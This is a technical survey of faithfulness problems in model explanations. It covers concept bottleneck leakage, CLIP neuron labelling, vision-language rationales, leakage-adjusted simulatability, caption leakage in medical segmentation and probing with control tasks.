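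Joint training favors this arrangement. The concept loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.105 for crows and −ln 0.7 = 0.357 for ravens, an average of 0.231. If every bird scored 1, the concept loss would be zero, but the predictor could not tell crows from ravens, and the task loss would be ln 2 = 0.693. Giving the concept loss more weight does not remove the incentive, because scores of 0.99 and 0.97 would carry the same information at an average concept loss of 0.020. The predictor would only need to multiply the score by a weight ten times as large. Independent training removes the incentive because the predictor's training inputs are all ones, so it cannot learn to use the gap.

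*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) summarises two 2021 papers that documented the problem. Margeloiu and colleagues used heat maps of concept encoders to show that an encoder can predict a concept accurately without relying only on the features specific to it. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that soft scores let a predictor use information about other concepts or the class.

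### Three measures of leakage

Write *Ĉ* for a score, *C* for the true concept and *Y* for the class, all as random variables. *Task leakage* occurs when

*I*(*Ĉ*; *Y*) > *I*(*C*; *Y*),

that is, when the score has more mutual information with the class than the true concept does. In the example, *I*(*C*; *Y*) is zero because the true concept never varies, and *I*(*Ĉ*; *Y*) is one bit because the score settles which of two equally likely species the bird is.

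*Inter-concept leakage* occurs when the score for concept *i* reveals more about another concept *j* than the true label for *i* does:

*I*(*Ĉ*ᵢ; *C*ⱼ) > *I*(*C*ᵢ; *C*ⱼ).

For example, if black wings and long bills were unrelated, a "black wings" score that also rose with bill length would leak information about the bill.

A third measure is *surplus accuracy*, max(Acc_model − Acc_optimal, 0), where Acc_optimal is the best accuracy possible from the true concepts alone. For the crows and ravens, surplus accuracy is 100% − 50%, or 50 percentage points.

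All three measures can miss leakage. Surplus accuracy is always zero when the true concepts determine the class, however much the scores leak. They do in the usual version of CUB, where every species has its own combination of attributes. The mutual-information measures are computed on one score, or one pair, at a time. Suppose two scores each deviate slightly up or down at random, in the same direction for crows and in opposite directions for ravens. Neither score alone gives any information about the species, but the two together determine it.

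### How much the scores hold

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that leakage follows from how these models are trained. Training requires a score to predict its concept but not to exclude other information, so in the worst case a score could encode the whole input and still meet the requirement.

To measure the extra content, they left some known factors out of the concept list. They then trained one classifier to predict an omitted factor *N* from the true concepts *C*, and another to predict it from both *C* and the model's internal scores *Z*. The share of the uncertainty about *N* that the scores remove is *I*(*N*; *Z* | *C*) / *H*(*N*), where *H* is the entropy, or total uncertainty. They also built a model that predicts each score from the true concept and penalises leakage, the part of the score that the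 concept cannot predict. For a yes-or-no concept, this pulls the score towards 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent.

| Dataset | Omitted information in an ordinary network | In a concept bottleneck model | With the strongest penalty | Task accuracy without penalty | Task accuracy with strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (simple objects) | 35.0% | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
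| Shapes3D (simple objects) | 45.5% | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 19.8% | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.5% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On the three photographic datasets, the concept bottleneck model retained almost as much omitted information as a network that had never been given concepts. On the two datasets of simple objects, MPI3D and Shapes3D, the penalty removed the omitted information, and accuracy collapsed. On CIFAR-10, the penalty hardly reduced the leakage. Two other designs, whose predictors receive only zeros and ones, scored 24.2% on MPI3D and 29.7% on Shapes3D. If those scores are close to the best that the concepts allow, most of the ordinary model's accuracy on these datasets, about 76 points on MPI3D and 70 on Shapes3D, came from information outside the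 concepts.

A low value on this measure does not prove that a model's concept scores carry only what their names say. With a weak penalty on Shapes3D, the scores held only 2.5% of the omitted information, but accuracy was still 100.0%. The measure covers omitted factors such as floor colour, while the predictor needs only the object's shape, which the scores can carry directly.

Some of the extra information in the concept scores does not help with the task. The scores reduced uncertainty about the vertical position of objects in MPI3D by 7.4% and about orientation in Shapes3D by 20.6%. Neural networks often keep information they do not need, so leakage can occur even when training does not reward it.

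### Hard concepts and shuffled labels

Rounding the scores to zeros and ones turns both 0.9 and 0.7 into 1, which removes the leak in the crow example. How much accuracy the model loses depends on what the concept list leaves out. In Park's experiments on CUB, which has a complete list, a hard model identified 67.3% of birds correctly and a soft one 67.5%. On MPI3D, where the concepts carry little information about the object's shape, the models that passed on only zeros and ones lost three quarters of their accuracy.

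Park's own design keeps hard concepts but takes into account that concepts occur together. It sorts images into *latent classes*, each with a typical combination of concepts, such as an all-black bird. Within a latent class, the concepts are independent. The probability of a list of concepts is therefore

*p*(*c* | *x*) = Σₖ πₖ(*x*) Πⱼ *p*(*c*ⱼ | *k*, *x*),

where πₖ(*x*) is the probability that image *x* belongs to latent class *k*. When a user corrects one concept, Bayes' rule raises the weight of the latent classes that fit the correction, and this updates the other concepts too. The design identified 72.4% of the birds in CUB. After five corrections per photograph it reached 96.9%, compared with 76.8% for a hard model that treats concepts as unrelated.

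Modeling how concepts occur together might also create another way for class information to leak. Park checked for this with a *shuffled-concept test*, which randomly reassigns the concept labels among the training images so that each image gets another image's list. The lists still contain realistic combinations, but they are unrelated to the image or its class. Park then retrained each model from scratch. If a model's predictions depend on what its concepts mean, its accuracy should fall to chance.

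On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, random guessing scores 1%. The latent-class model and the ordinary hard model both scored 1.0%. A *stochastic* model, which represents the links between concepts with a bell-shaped distribution over the scores, reached 5.0%. A *label-free* model, which learns soft scores from a frozen network's activations using concept labels from the image-and-text model CLIP, reached 65.3%. It had scored 64.8% with the correct labels, so its accuracy did not depend on its concepts being meaningful.

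Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain how this can happen. Suppose a network's activations *a* vary in only *m* independent directions, so that *a* = *Uz* for some shorter list *z* of *m* numbers. Now replace the concepts with *K* random weighted sums of the activations, *ĉ* = *Pa*. If *K* is at least *m*, there are enough equations to solve for the original activations:

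*a* = *U*(*PU*)⁺*ĉ*,

where ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, a generalisation of dividing by a matrix. A final layer can undo the random sums in this way and then classify the image as the original network did. On CIFAR-100, the accuracy of random "concepts" approached that of the network without a bottleneck as their number grew. Several published methods with meaningful concepts did only marginally better than the same number of random ones.

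The shuffled-concept test shows what a design can do without meaningful concepts. It does not measure how much a finished model leaks, because it tests a retrained one. Park therefore also gave the finished models correct concept values. Revealing all the concepts made the latent-class, hard and stochastic models more accurate and the label-free model much less accurate. On CIFAR-10, revealing 50 of the 143 concepts raised the latent-class model's accuracy from 87.7% to 89.9% and lowered the label-free model's from 86.7% to 77.8%.

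### Penalising leakage during training

Another remedy keeps soft scores but makes leakage costly. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained a model to sort news articles with photographs into sports, music, food and technology, using 195 concepts. They added this term to the loss for each concept:

[ ( *I*(*Ĉ*; *Y*) − *I*(*C*; *Y*) ) / *H*(*Y*) ]².

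Training reduces the task leakage, divided by the total uncertainty about the class and then squared. Training can only reduce a quantity that changes smoothly with the model's weights, so the mutual information was estimated from smooth curves instead of counts in bins.

For example, early in training, the scores for the concept "athletic performance" were highest for sports articles, as they should be, but they also separated food from music and technology. Later, those three categories had nearly the same scores. In a test, adding the penalty reduced task leakage from 0.279 to 0.075, while accuracy fell only from 98.18% to 97.97%. Inter-concept leakage also fell, although the penalty does not target it.

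The form of the final layer also matters. Moreau and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a layer that learns a separate curve for each pair of concept and category. Task leakage fell from 0.208 to 0.145, and the error in the concept scores halved. A weighted sum cannot represent, for instance, a concept that stops mattering above some level, and joint training can compensate by distorting the concept's score.

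The penalised model did not always leak the least. On 15 species from CUB, with the larger of two underlying networks, its task leakage was 0.045, against 0.025 for an independently trained model, although the independent model's accuracy was 13 points lower. The "true" concept values *C* for the news articles are also a questionable reference point, because other models assigned them by measuring how similar each article and photograph was to the concept's name. If those values already separated food from technology, the penalty would preserve the separation. Because of the square, it would even penalise a score for containing less information about the category than *C* does.

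### Concepts learned from other images

To build a *post-hoc* concept bottleneck model, developers freeze a trained network, find a direction in its activations for each concept, and train a new final layer on the resulting concept scores. This allows concept explanations for networks that were built without concepts. But the task's images rarely have concept labels, so developers either learn the directions from a separate, annotated collection or have another model label the task's images.

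Schmalwasser and colleagues tested both approaches on drawings of geometric objects, each with a shape, a colour and a texture. The task was to assign a single object to one of 36 classes. They learned concepts such as "striped" from four sets of images, ranging from single objects like those in the task to quite different ones, such as abstract patterns. They then compared a final layer trained on the scores in the usual way with one that applied a fixed rule for converting the true shape, colour and texture into the correct class.

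| Images used to learn the concepts | Concept accuracy on those images | Concept accuracy on the task | Task accuracy, trained layer | Task accuracy, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single objects, as in the task | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 100% | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 82% | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Visually different images | 98% | 77% | 100% | 21% |

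In the last row, a developer would see concepts that are 98% accurate where they were learned and a model that is always right. Only the fixed rule, which assumes the concept names are accurate, reveals that they are wrong. Even the 77% overstates how good the detectors are, because an object has only one shape, one colour and one texture, so most concepts are absent and a detector that always answered "absent" would usually be right. In the second row, by contrast, the detectors were often wrong about whether a concept was present, but the directions they had learned were nearly correct. The cut-off between "present" and "absent" was probably in the wrong place, but the fixed rule still worked.

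Schmalwasser and colleagues call a detector faithful if its scores match the true concepts on the task's images. Passing this test does not show that the detector describes what the model computed, since a detector could recognise stripes perfectly in a network whose original final layer ignored them. But failing it makes an explanation false, because "the model chose this class because the object is striped" cannot be right if the score does not track stripes.

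Mismatch and leakage did not rise and fall together. One leakage score was highest, at 0.56, for the model whose detectors were perfect, and lowest, at 0.41, for the one with the worst mismatch. Schmalwasser and colleagues also point out that the fixed rule, when applied to badly learned concepts, has mismatch but no leakage. Its leakage is zero by definition, because a fixed rule cannot learn to exploit extra information. All the trained layers they examined leaked to some extent, but the fixed rule shows that eliminating leakage would not correct a wrong name.

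Developers can look for this kind of mismatch without concept labels for the task. They train a classifier to tell the activations of the borrowed images from those of the task's images, then calculate 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the classifier's error rate. The score is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it is always right. The score's correlation with the actual loss of concept accuracy was above 0.9 on the drawings and above 0.85 in a test that paired CUB with a general image collection. The method assumes that a concept means the same thing in both collections and that only the images differ.

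When another model supplies the labels, the pattern of its errors matters more than their number. If a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, a striped object is still labelled "striped" three times out of four, and a detector trained on many examples can learn the right direction. In the experiment, the fixed rule scored 98% with such labels. But if the errors are systematic, such as labelling every picture of water "boat", the detector learns them too. With labels from Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects matching a text description, the fixed rule scored 4%, barely above the 2.8% expected from guessing, while the trained layer scored 100%. Grounding DINO learned from natural photographs and struggled with the drawings, so 4% may be unusually low. However, the errors of all three labelling models tested on CUB were also systematic.

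### Concept interventions

In a *concept intervention*, someone replaces a score with the concept's true value and reruns the label predictor. Users can do this to correct a mistake, and researchers use it to check whether the predictor relies on what the concept means. If it does, correct values should improve its predictions. In the crow example, setting "black wings" to 1 for every bird erases the difference between 0.9 and 0.7 that the model depended on. The model then predicts "crow" every time, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

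The results for trained models mostly fit this pattern. Almudévar and colleagues found that correcting many concepts could increase the errors of ordinary concept bottleneck models. Moreau and colleagues found that, of the models they compared, only the one with the leakage penalty improved consistently as they corrected more concepts, and one of the other models got worse.

A fall in accuracy after concepts are corrected does not prove leakage. In one of Park's experiments on CIFAR-10, even the hard model lost accuracy when nearly all 143 concepts had been corrected, although it had stayed close to chance in the shuffled-concept test. The replacement value can also lower accuracy. Many models use scores without upper or lower limits, so no particular number means "present", and developers often choose the 95th percentile of the scores seen in the data.

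An improvement shows that the predictor responds correctly to the concept, but it does not prove that the explanation is complete, because other information may still have determined the original prediction. Measuring how much of the effect passed through the named concept requires mediation analysis.

### The defence of leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. A reptile is hard to recognise, for example, from a list without "scales". The input then contains information about the class that the true concepts lack (*I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*) > 0), so a model that uses only the concepts cannot be accurate. Since people are reluctant to give up accuracy for interpretability, developers will either allow some leakage or abandon concept models.

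Espinosa Zarlenga therefore proposes to allow *benign leakage*. Each concept's representation should consist of a part that encodes the concept, which an intervention changes, and a remainder *R*, which an intervention leaves alone. The remainders should together supply what the concepts lack, so that *I*(*Y*; *R* | *C*) is close to *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*). To encourage this, training adds the task loss that the model would have if someone set every concept to its true value. With an ideal predictor, the lowest possible value of that loss is

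*H*(*Y* | *C*, *R*) = *H*(*Y* | *C*) − *I*(*Y*; *R* | *C*).

The term *H*(*Y* | *C*) does not depend on the model. Minimising the loss therefore maximises what the remainder adds to the true concepts.

The main experiment used CUB with only 22 of its 112 concepts. A leak-free baseline, trained independently, identified 47.6% of the birds. A *hybrid* model had 500 unnamed activations alongside the 22 concept scores and was trained with the extra loss. It identified 73.3% of the birds, its concept scores were about as accurate as the baseline's, and it responded better to interventions. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights in the two models' final layers. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same, against 4.45 for two leak-free models that differed only in their random starting point. When the hybrid was trained without the extra loss, the overlap was 2.01.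 Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that if the leak-free model counts as interpretable, the hybrid should too.

The gain in accuracy is large, and the experiments refute the claim that leakage always makes interventions useless, though it can. With the short concept list, interventions had little effect on several leaky models trained without the extra loss. In a test with only 9 of 85 animal attributes, some soft models trained with the extra loss started out more accurate than the leak-free baseline but lost accuracy as corrections overwrote their scores, much like the model for crows and ravens.

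The evidence that the explanation survives is weaker. The extra loss trains a model to give the right answer after an intervention, so doing well on interventions is no longer strong evidence of how the model behaves without one. In another of Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments, an ordinary network trained with the extra loss but no concept loss also became responsive to interventions on 22 chosen neurons. Those neurons were not a bottleneck, so the network could use all its other neurons to make its normal predictions.

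Many small weights can together affect a prediction more than a few large ones, so comparing the five largest weights does not show how much the unnamed activations contribute. Suppose each of the 500 unnamed activations has a weight of 0.1 and varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. Together they contribute a standard deviation of 0.1 × √500, or about 2.2. A yes-or-no concept that is present in half the images and has a weight of 2 contributes a standard deviation of only 1. The 26-point gain in accuracy also suggests that the predictions depend heavily on the unnamed activations.

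Espinosa Zarlenga replies that explanations from a leak-free model are also partial when the concept list is incomplete. This reply confuses explaining the bird's species with explaining the model's prediction. A leak-free model's concepts cannot fully explain why the bird belongs to its species, but unlike the hybrid model's concepts, they account for everything the final layer used, even when the model gets the species wrong.

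Leakage may also let in spurious correlations. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the concern is legitimate but sets it aside because any neural network can learn such correlations. But a bottleneck is supposed to make them easier to notice. If the pneumonia classifier that relied on a hospital's tag had 500 unnamed activations alongside its list of medical findings, the tag could affect the diagnosis through those activations without appearing in the list.

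When concept lists are incomplete, leakage can make a model more accurate and leave it open to correction, but the concepts then explain only part of each prediction. How misleading this is depends on where the extra information is stored. In the hybrid model, it has its own activations, and an explanation could report their total contribution alongside the contributions of the named concepts. When the extra information is inside a named concept's score, the explanation attributes its effect to that concept. For the crow, an accurate explanation would attribute nothing to black wings, which both species have, and everything to unnamed information.

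## Text explanations written from captions, reports or known answers

Bottleneck models take their concepts from a fixed list, but other explainers can use almost any word because they include a second model trained on captions, medical reports or human-written explanations. How much this outside information can mislead depends on what else constrains the explanation, which may be the explained model's activations, a heat map or only the model's final answer.

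### Naming neurons with CLIP

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a list of numbers. OpenAI trained CLIP on images and captions from the internet to make the two lists similar for an image and its own caption, and dissimilar for an image and another image's caption. The inner product of the lists therefore measures how well a text fits an image.

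Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, used CLIP to name individual neurons in other vision networks. Their method needs a set of probing images and a list of words, but no labels:

1. CLIP turns each image into a list *I*ᵢ and each word into a list *T*ⱼ. The *concept-activation matrix* has the entries *P*ᵢⱼ = *I*ᵢ · *T*ⱼ, so each column shows how well one word fits every image.
2. The explained network processes the same images. A neuron's *activation record* lists its average activation for each image.
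3. The neuron gets the word whose column best matches its activation record.

Despite its name, the concept-activation matrix depends only on CLIP, the words and the images, and contains nothing from the explained network. The network contributes the activation record, as an invented example with two words shows.

| Image | Neuron's activation | CLIP's score for "grass" | CLIP's score for "dog" |
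|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a lawn | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Cow in a meadow | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Dog on a sofa | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Car on a road | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The neuron's record has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the "grass" column and 0.63 with the "dog" column, so the label is "grass". A neuron that responded to the two dogs would get the label "dog" from the same matrix. But if the word list did not include "grass", the first neuron would be labeled "dog" too. And if the only images were the dog on the lawn and the car, the two columns would be identical, and the activations would not show which word was right.

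In practice, cosine similarity worked poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. Oikarinen and Weng got better results by concentrating on the set *B* of images that activate it most. In its simpler form, their score for a word *t* is

log *p*(*t* | *B*) − λ log *p*(*t*),

where *p*(*t* | *B*) is the probability, according to CLIP, that the word fits those images. The second term penalises words that fit most images, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

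One test of the labels used the output neurons of a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each output neuron's correct name is the name of its class. The labels' average similarity to the class names, where 1 means identical in meaning, was 0.42 with a list of 3,000 words, 0.53 with 20,000 words and 0.97 with a list of the class names themselves. Switching from ImageNet photographs to the small images of CIFAR-100 lowered the 20,000-word score to 0.37. The network was the same throughout, so all of these differences came from outside information.

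Neurons inside a network have no correct names to compare the descriptions with. Oikarinen and Weng found the descriptions a good match for 65.5% of 500 randomly chosen neurons. They note that the method sometimes gives a higher-level concept than the one a neuron responds to, so it might label a neuron that responds to orange stripes "tiger".

In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) applied the method to four vision transformers with the same 20,000 words. They kept only neurons whose match was better than the average for their layer, which left 1,450 of the words. These included "green" and "elephant", but also "fujifilm", "firefox" and "slashdot". A label like "firefox" probably reflects CLIP's internet captions more than anything the network learned, though the neuron may still respond to something specific.

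The main finding is less vulnerable to this problem. Colours dominated the labels in early layers, and objects and living things became common in later ones. CLIP, the words and the images were the same for every layer, so outside information alone cannot explain the difference.

*Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge* (Sammani and Deligiannis, 2024) explains CLIP's classifications by using CLIP to match parts of an image to short descriptions such as "a long snout". CLIP's knowledge is not outside information when CLIP is the explained model, but the descriptions are, because a language model wrote the list of 4,229 used for ImageNet.

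### A vision-language model with a heat map

A vision-language model, which is a language model that also accepts images, can write a whole explanation instead of choosing a word. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models*, first make a heat map of the explained classifier's prediction. They then black out the parts of the image that the map marks as unimportant, multiplying each pixel by

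*M* = 1 / (1 + exp(α(β − *v*))),

where *v* is the pixel's importance from 0 to 1. With α = 25 and β = 0.4, a pixel of importance 0.6 keeps 99% of its brightness, and one of importance 0.2 keeps less than 1%. The vision-language model receives the masked image and the predicted label. It explains how the visible objects relate to the label and scores the match from 0 to 5.

The classifier constrains this text much less than a neuron's activation record constrains its label. Suppose the visible region is a dog's head and the classifier responded to the collar. The vision-language model will probably mention the ears and snout, because those are the usual reasons for calling something a dog. A second classifier that did use the ears could produce the same heat map and label. The vision-language model would then receive the same input for both, so it could not distinguish them.

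Nguyen and colleagues read 200 outputs and accepted 85.6% of those from GPT-4o-mini and 79.4% of those from Gemini 1.5 Flash. They rejected an output if it contained incorrect information, did not match the predicted object or did not fit its own score. These criteria test whether an output is plausible, since none of them concerns what the classifier computed.

Another experiment gives some evidence that the pipeline's output depends on the classifier. It used 31 classifiers trained to distinguish cats from dogs, some of them on data in which every cat picture had a red dot in the corner. The share of images with a wrong prediction or a low score was higher for the classifiers trained with the dot, with a correlation of 0.70. Wrong predictions could account for part of this difference, and they can be counted without an explanation. The rest shows that the heat map can reveal when a classifier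 relies on the wrong part of an image, but it doesn't show that the written reasons are correct.

The heat map may itself be uninformative. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, cites earlier tests in which some heat-map methods were insensitive to the model's parameters. Text based on such a map could describe the picture well but have almost no connection to the model.

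### Sentences written to fit a class label

Researchers were generating reasons for image classifiers' decisions before these models existed. In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network, an older kind of text generator, on bird photographs from the CUB dataset and people's descriptions of them. The network received a bird classifier's image features and predicted species, and wrote sentences such as "this is a black bird with a red eye and a pointy black beak".

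Training rewarded the network for matching the human descriptions and for writing sentences that revealed the species. The second reward was *p*(*C* | *w*), the probability that a separate text classifier assigned to the correct species *C* from the sentence *w* alone. The classifier identified the species from 59% of the resulting sentences, compared with 22% for a network that received only the image and was trained without this reward.

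A network given only the species name wrote the same sentence for every bird of that species, yet it scored 43.8 for similarity to people's descriptions of the individual photographs, slightly above the 42.0 of a network given only the image. The full system scored 56.7, so the image did help.

Hendricks and colleagues also kept the photograph and changed the species label. When they labelled photographs of a cliff swallow and a Baltimore oriole as the very colourful painted bunting, the sentences mentioned colours that the pictured birds did not have. For the orange oriole, those colours were red and yellow, which suggests that the image still had some influence.

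They distinguished *introspection*, which explains how a model reached its output, from *justification*, which explains how the visible evidence fits the output. They chose justification because it might be more useful to non-experts, and did not present the sentences as accounts of the classifier's computation.

Two years later, Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Grounding Visual Explanations*, tried to keep explanations from mentioning attributes that were typical of the species but missing from the picture. Their system generated 100 candidate sentences and searched the image for each phrase, such as "red beak". A second network, the *phrase-critic*, then scored how well each sentence matched what the system had found. It was trained on correct descriptions paired with altered ones, in which a "yellow belly" might become a "yellow beak". The share of sentences in which people found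 every phrase correct rose from 52% to 62%. But the phrase-critic checks sentences only against the photograph, so it would give "red beak" a high score for any bird with a red beak, even if the classifier had not used the beak.

### Explaining a self-driving car

*Attentive Explanations* (2016) showed that a model may attend to different parts of an image when making a decision and when justifying it. In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018), Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues tried to make these parts match. The model they explained was a network that predicted a car's acceleration and change of course from dashboard video. It weighted the regions of each frame with an attention map, and regions with no weight could not affect its output.

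Kim and colleagues compared three text generators, all of which received the driving network's outputs. The first also used the driving network's attention map. The second had its own attention map but was penalized during training when that map differed from the driving network's. The third had its own map and no penalty. They called the first two kinds of explanation *introspective*, because they used the driving network's internal state, and the third a *rationalization*.

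In one example, the driving network attended to the vehicle ahead. The introspective explanation was that the car in front was moving slowly, while the rationalization was that the car was turning right. But human judges rated the methods about equally. They judged 62.4% of explanations correct with the shared map, 66.0% with the penalty and 64.0% with neither. With only 250 stretches of video, each percentage has a standard error of about three points, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

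Even a reliable difference would not have shown which explanations were more faithful, because a judge cannot tell from a video what the driving network used. The training sentences had the same limitation, since they came from people who watched recordings of human drivers, imagined themselves as driving instructors, and wrote down what the driver did and why. Kim and colleagues acknowledged that these sentences were often rationalizations and that nobody could obtain true explanations for the network. Sharing an attention map controls which parts of the image the text generator uses, but the generator still learns what counts as a reason from the observers' sentences.

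Researchers have also used "faithful" for a weaker property. Veerubhotla, Poddar and colleagues (2023) call an explanation faithful if it depends strongly on the predicted label. In *Few Shot Rationale Generation using Self-Training with Dual Teachers*, they trained a text generator to be as uncertain as possible about its explanation when that label was hidden. But a generator could meet this definition by writing a standard reason for each label, without access to how the model chose the label.

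### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

One way to test an explanation is to ask whether it helps someone predict the model's output, a property called *simulatability*. An explanation can pass this test trivially by restating the output, whether or not that output is correct. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a score that tries to adjust for this leakage.

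A *simulator*, which can be a person or another model, predicts the output *ŷ* three times: from the input *x* alone, from the input and the explanation *e*, and from the explanation alone. If the explanation alone is enough, it counts as leaking. The score is calculated separately for the leaking and non-leaking groups, as the average of

1[*ŷ* | *x*, *e*] − 1[*ŷ* | *x*],

where 1[·] is 1 if the simulator's prediction from that information is right and 0 otherwise. The leakage-adjusted simulatability, or LAS, is the plain average of the two groups' results, however many items each contains.

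Suppose that 90 of 100 explanations leak the answer, and that the other ten tend to mislead.

| Group | Items | Right from the input alone | Right with the explanation too | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 90 | 54 | 90 | +40 points |
| Not leaking | 10 | 7 | 3 | −40 points |
| All | 100 | 61 | 93 | +32 points |

The raw gain of 32 points looks impressive, but the LAS is (40 − 40) / 2 = 0.

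The correction is only partial. If the ten non-leaking explanations had been useless instead of misleading, the simulator would have gotten seven of those ten items right with or without them. The LAS would then be (40 + 0) / 2 = 20 points, although the entire gain came from explanations that revealed the answer. Grouping the items stops the leaking explanations from dominating the average, but it does not remove the leaked answer's effect within their group. Reporting both groups' results is therefore safer than reporting only the average.

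Hase and colleagues used the language model T5 as the simulator. They tested explanations for multiple-choice questions and for SNLI, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one explainer on SNLI, the simulator was right 99.97% of the time, but the LAS was only 4.34 points, with a margin of error of 4.12. For another, the simulator was right 93.7% of the time and the LAS was −15.8, mainly because the non-leaking explanations misled the simulator.

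A good reason often makes the conclusion obvious, so leakage is not necessarily a fault. On SNLI, T5 could identify the answer from about 97% of the explanations people wrote. But leakage distorts human judgements of quality. When crowd workers rated explanations from one to five, the best predictor of their ratings on both tasks was whether the explanation alone revealed the answer. LAS did not correlate well with the ratings.

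Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira (2026) argue in *WeNLEX*, a paper on chest X-rays, that a text generator trained on clinicians' explanations learns the clinicians' reasoning, not the classifier's. Jacovi and Goldberg made a similar argument. The WeNLEX system needs only five clinician-written explanations per diagnosis. During training, it turns each explanation it generates into an image and runs the classifier on that image. The classifier's response has to resemble its response to the original X-ray.

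The WeNLEX paper measured simulatability by asking a medical vision-language model to recover the classifier's prediction. The model succeeded 82% of the time from the X-ray alone, 89% from the X-ray and the explanation, and 90% from the explanation alone. The explanation helped, but it could have done so just by naming the disease. A separate test of faithfulness covered the regions that each explanation referred to. This changed the classifier's decision for 91% of WeNLEX's explanations and 98% of those from a conventionally trained system. The result does not support the claim that conventional training produces less faithful explanations, but the test may not be able to distinguish good explanations from bad ones, because nearly all of them passed.

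### Changing the text while the model stays fixed

A more direct way to find out what paired text contributes is to change only the text. In *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts*, Nataraj, Das and colleagues (2026) did this with published models that outline diseased areas in medical images. These models receive a caption with each image, such as "one small pink circle polyp, located in right of the image".

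The captions contained part of the answer. For colonoscopy and breast ultrasound, a program chose the size word using the correct outline, which was later used to score the model. "Small" meant that the polyp or tumour covered less than 8% of the image, "medium" 8% to 30%, and "large" more than 30%. For chest X-rays, annotators listed the affected lung zones and checked them against the correct outline.

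The researchers gave one of the models, MedCLIPSeg, each image with its own caption, another image's caption or an uninformative one. They also tried captions that kept only the size word or the lung zones. The scores range from 0 to 100 and measure overlap with the correct outline.

| Images | Uninformative caption | Another image's caption | Own caption | Share of the gain from size or zone alone |
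|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy, same source as training | 81.0 | 81.0 | 90.2 | 88% |
| Colonoscopy, one of four other sources | 54.6 | 73.8 | 79.2 | 92% |
| Chest X-ray | 60.2 | 70.7 | 83.4 | 91% |
| Breast ultrasound | 71.7 | 59.5 | 85.7 | 31% |

In the second row, a caption written for a different image produced most of the improvement. Without a caption, the model tended to mark too much of the image, and almost any caption brought the marked area closer to a typical size. Most of the remaining improvement came from the size word. Replacing "polyp" with "rock" in the colonoscopy captions did not make the results worse. On breast ultrasound, 30 of the 65 captions for images with a tumour also named the diagnosis, always correctly. The size word and diagnosis together accounted for 70% of the gain.

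These models read the captions, so the captions are not outside information in the sense used for explainers. But an explainer given the same captions would receive part of the correct answer. Nataraj and colleagues checked how much the captions reveal by predicting the size of the diseased area from their words, without an image model. On six of seven test sets, the predictions accounted for 54% to 77% of the variation in size (on a logarithmic scale). Developers could run the same check on any text before giving it to an explainer.

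Changing an input can show that it affects a model's answer, but the effect can be hard to interpret. *ModaLens* (2026) proposes swap tests for medical vision-language models that read a report along with an image. In an additional test without reports, swapping the image changed the answer in 48% of 186 cases. Some of those changes may have been appropriate because the new image showed something different. Others may have been due to instability in the model.

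*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) tests whether a system relies on the image by replacing the X-ray either with another that has the same correct answer or with one that has the opposite answer. Among cases the system originally got right, the score is the percentage of answers that change after opposite-answer swaps minus the percentage that change after same-answer swaps. A system that ignores the image scores zero. If the rates were 60% and 50%, the score would be 10 points, because most of the changes would also have happened with a same-answer swap.

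The same comparison would work for an explainer that reads medical reports. Researchers could keep the X-ray and the classifier's activations and output fixed, and replace the report with one from another patient. If the stated reason changed more often when the new report described a different finding than when it described the same finding, the report's medical content would be affecting the explanation.

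## Probes and automatic feature labels

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as the tense of a verb, from a network's activations. Researchers freeze the network, record its activations for many inputs, label each one and train the probe on the pairs. The labels are information that the network never received. The probe uses them only in training, unlike an explainer that reads captions or medical reports every time it runs. If the probe labels new activations correctly, researchers often conclude that the network represents tense, but the probe may have learned from the labels to compute something that the network does not.

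### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model released in 2018. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activation for each of 45 parts of speech and picks the one with the highest sum. Larger probes are neural networks with a hidden layer. The word being processed can usually be identified from the activation, so a probe could get most answers right by memorising which part of speech goes with which word.

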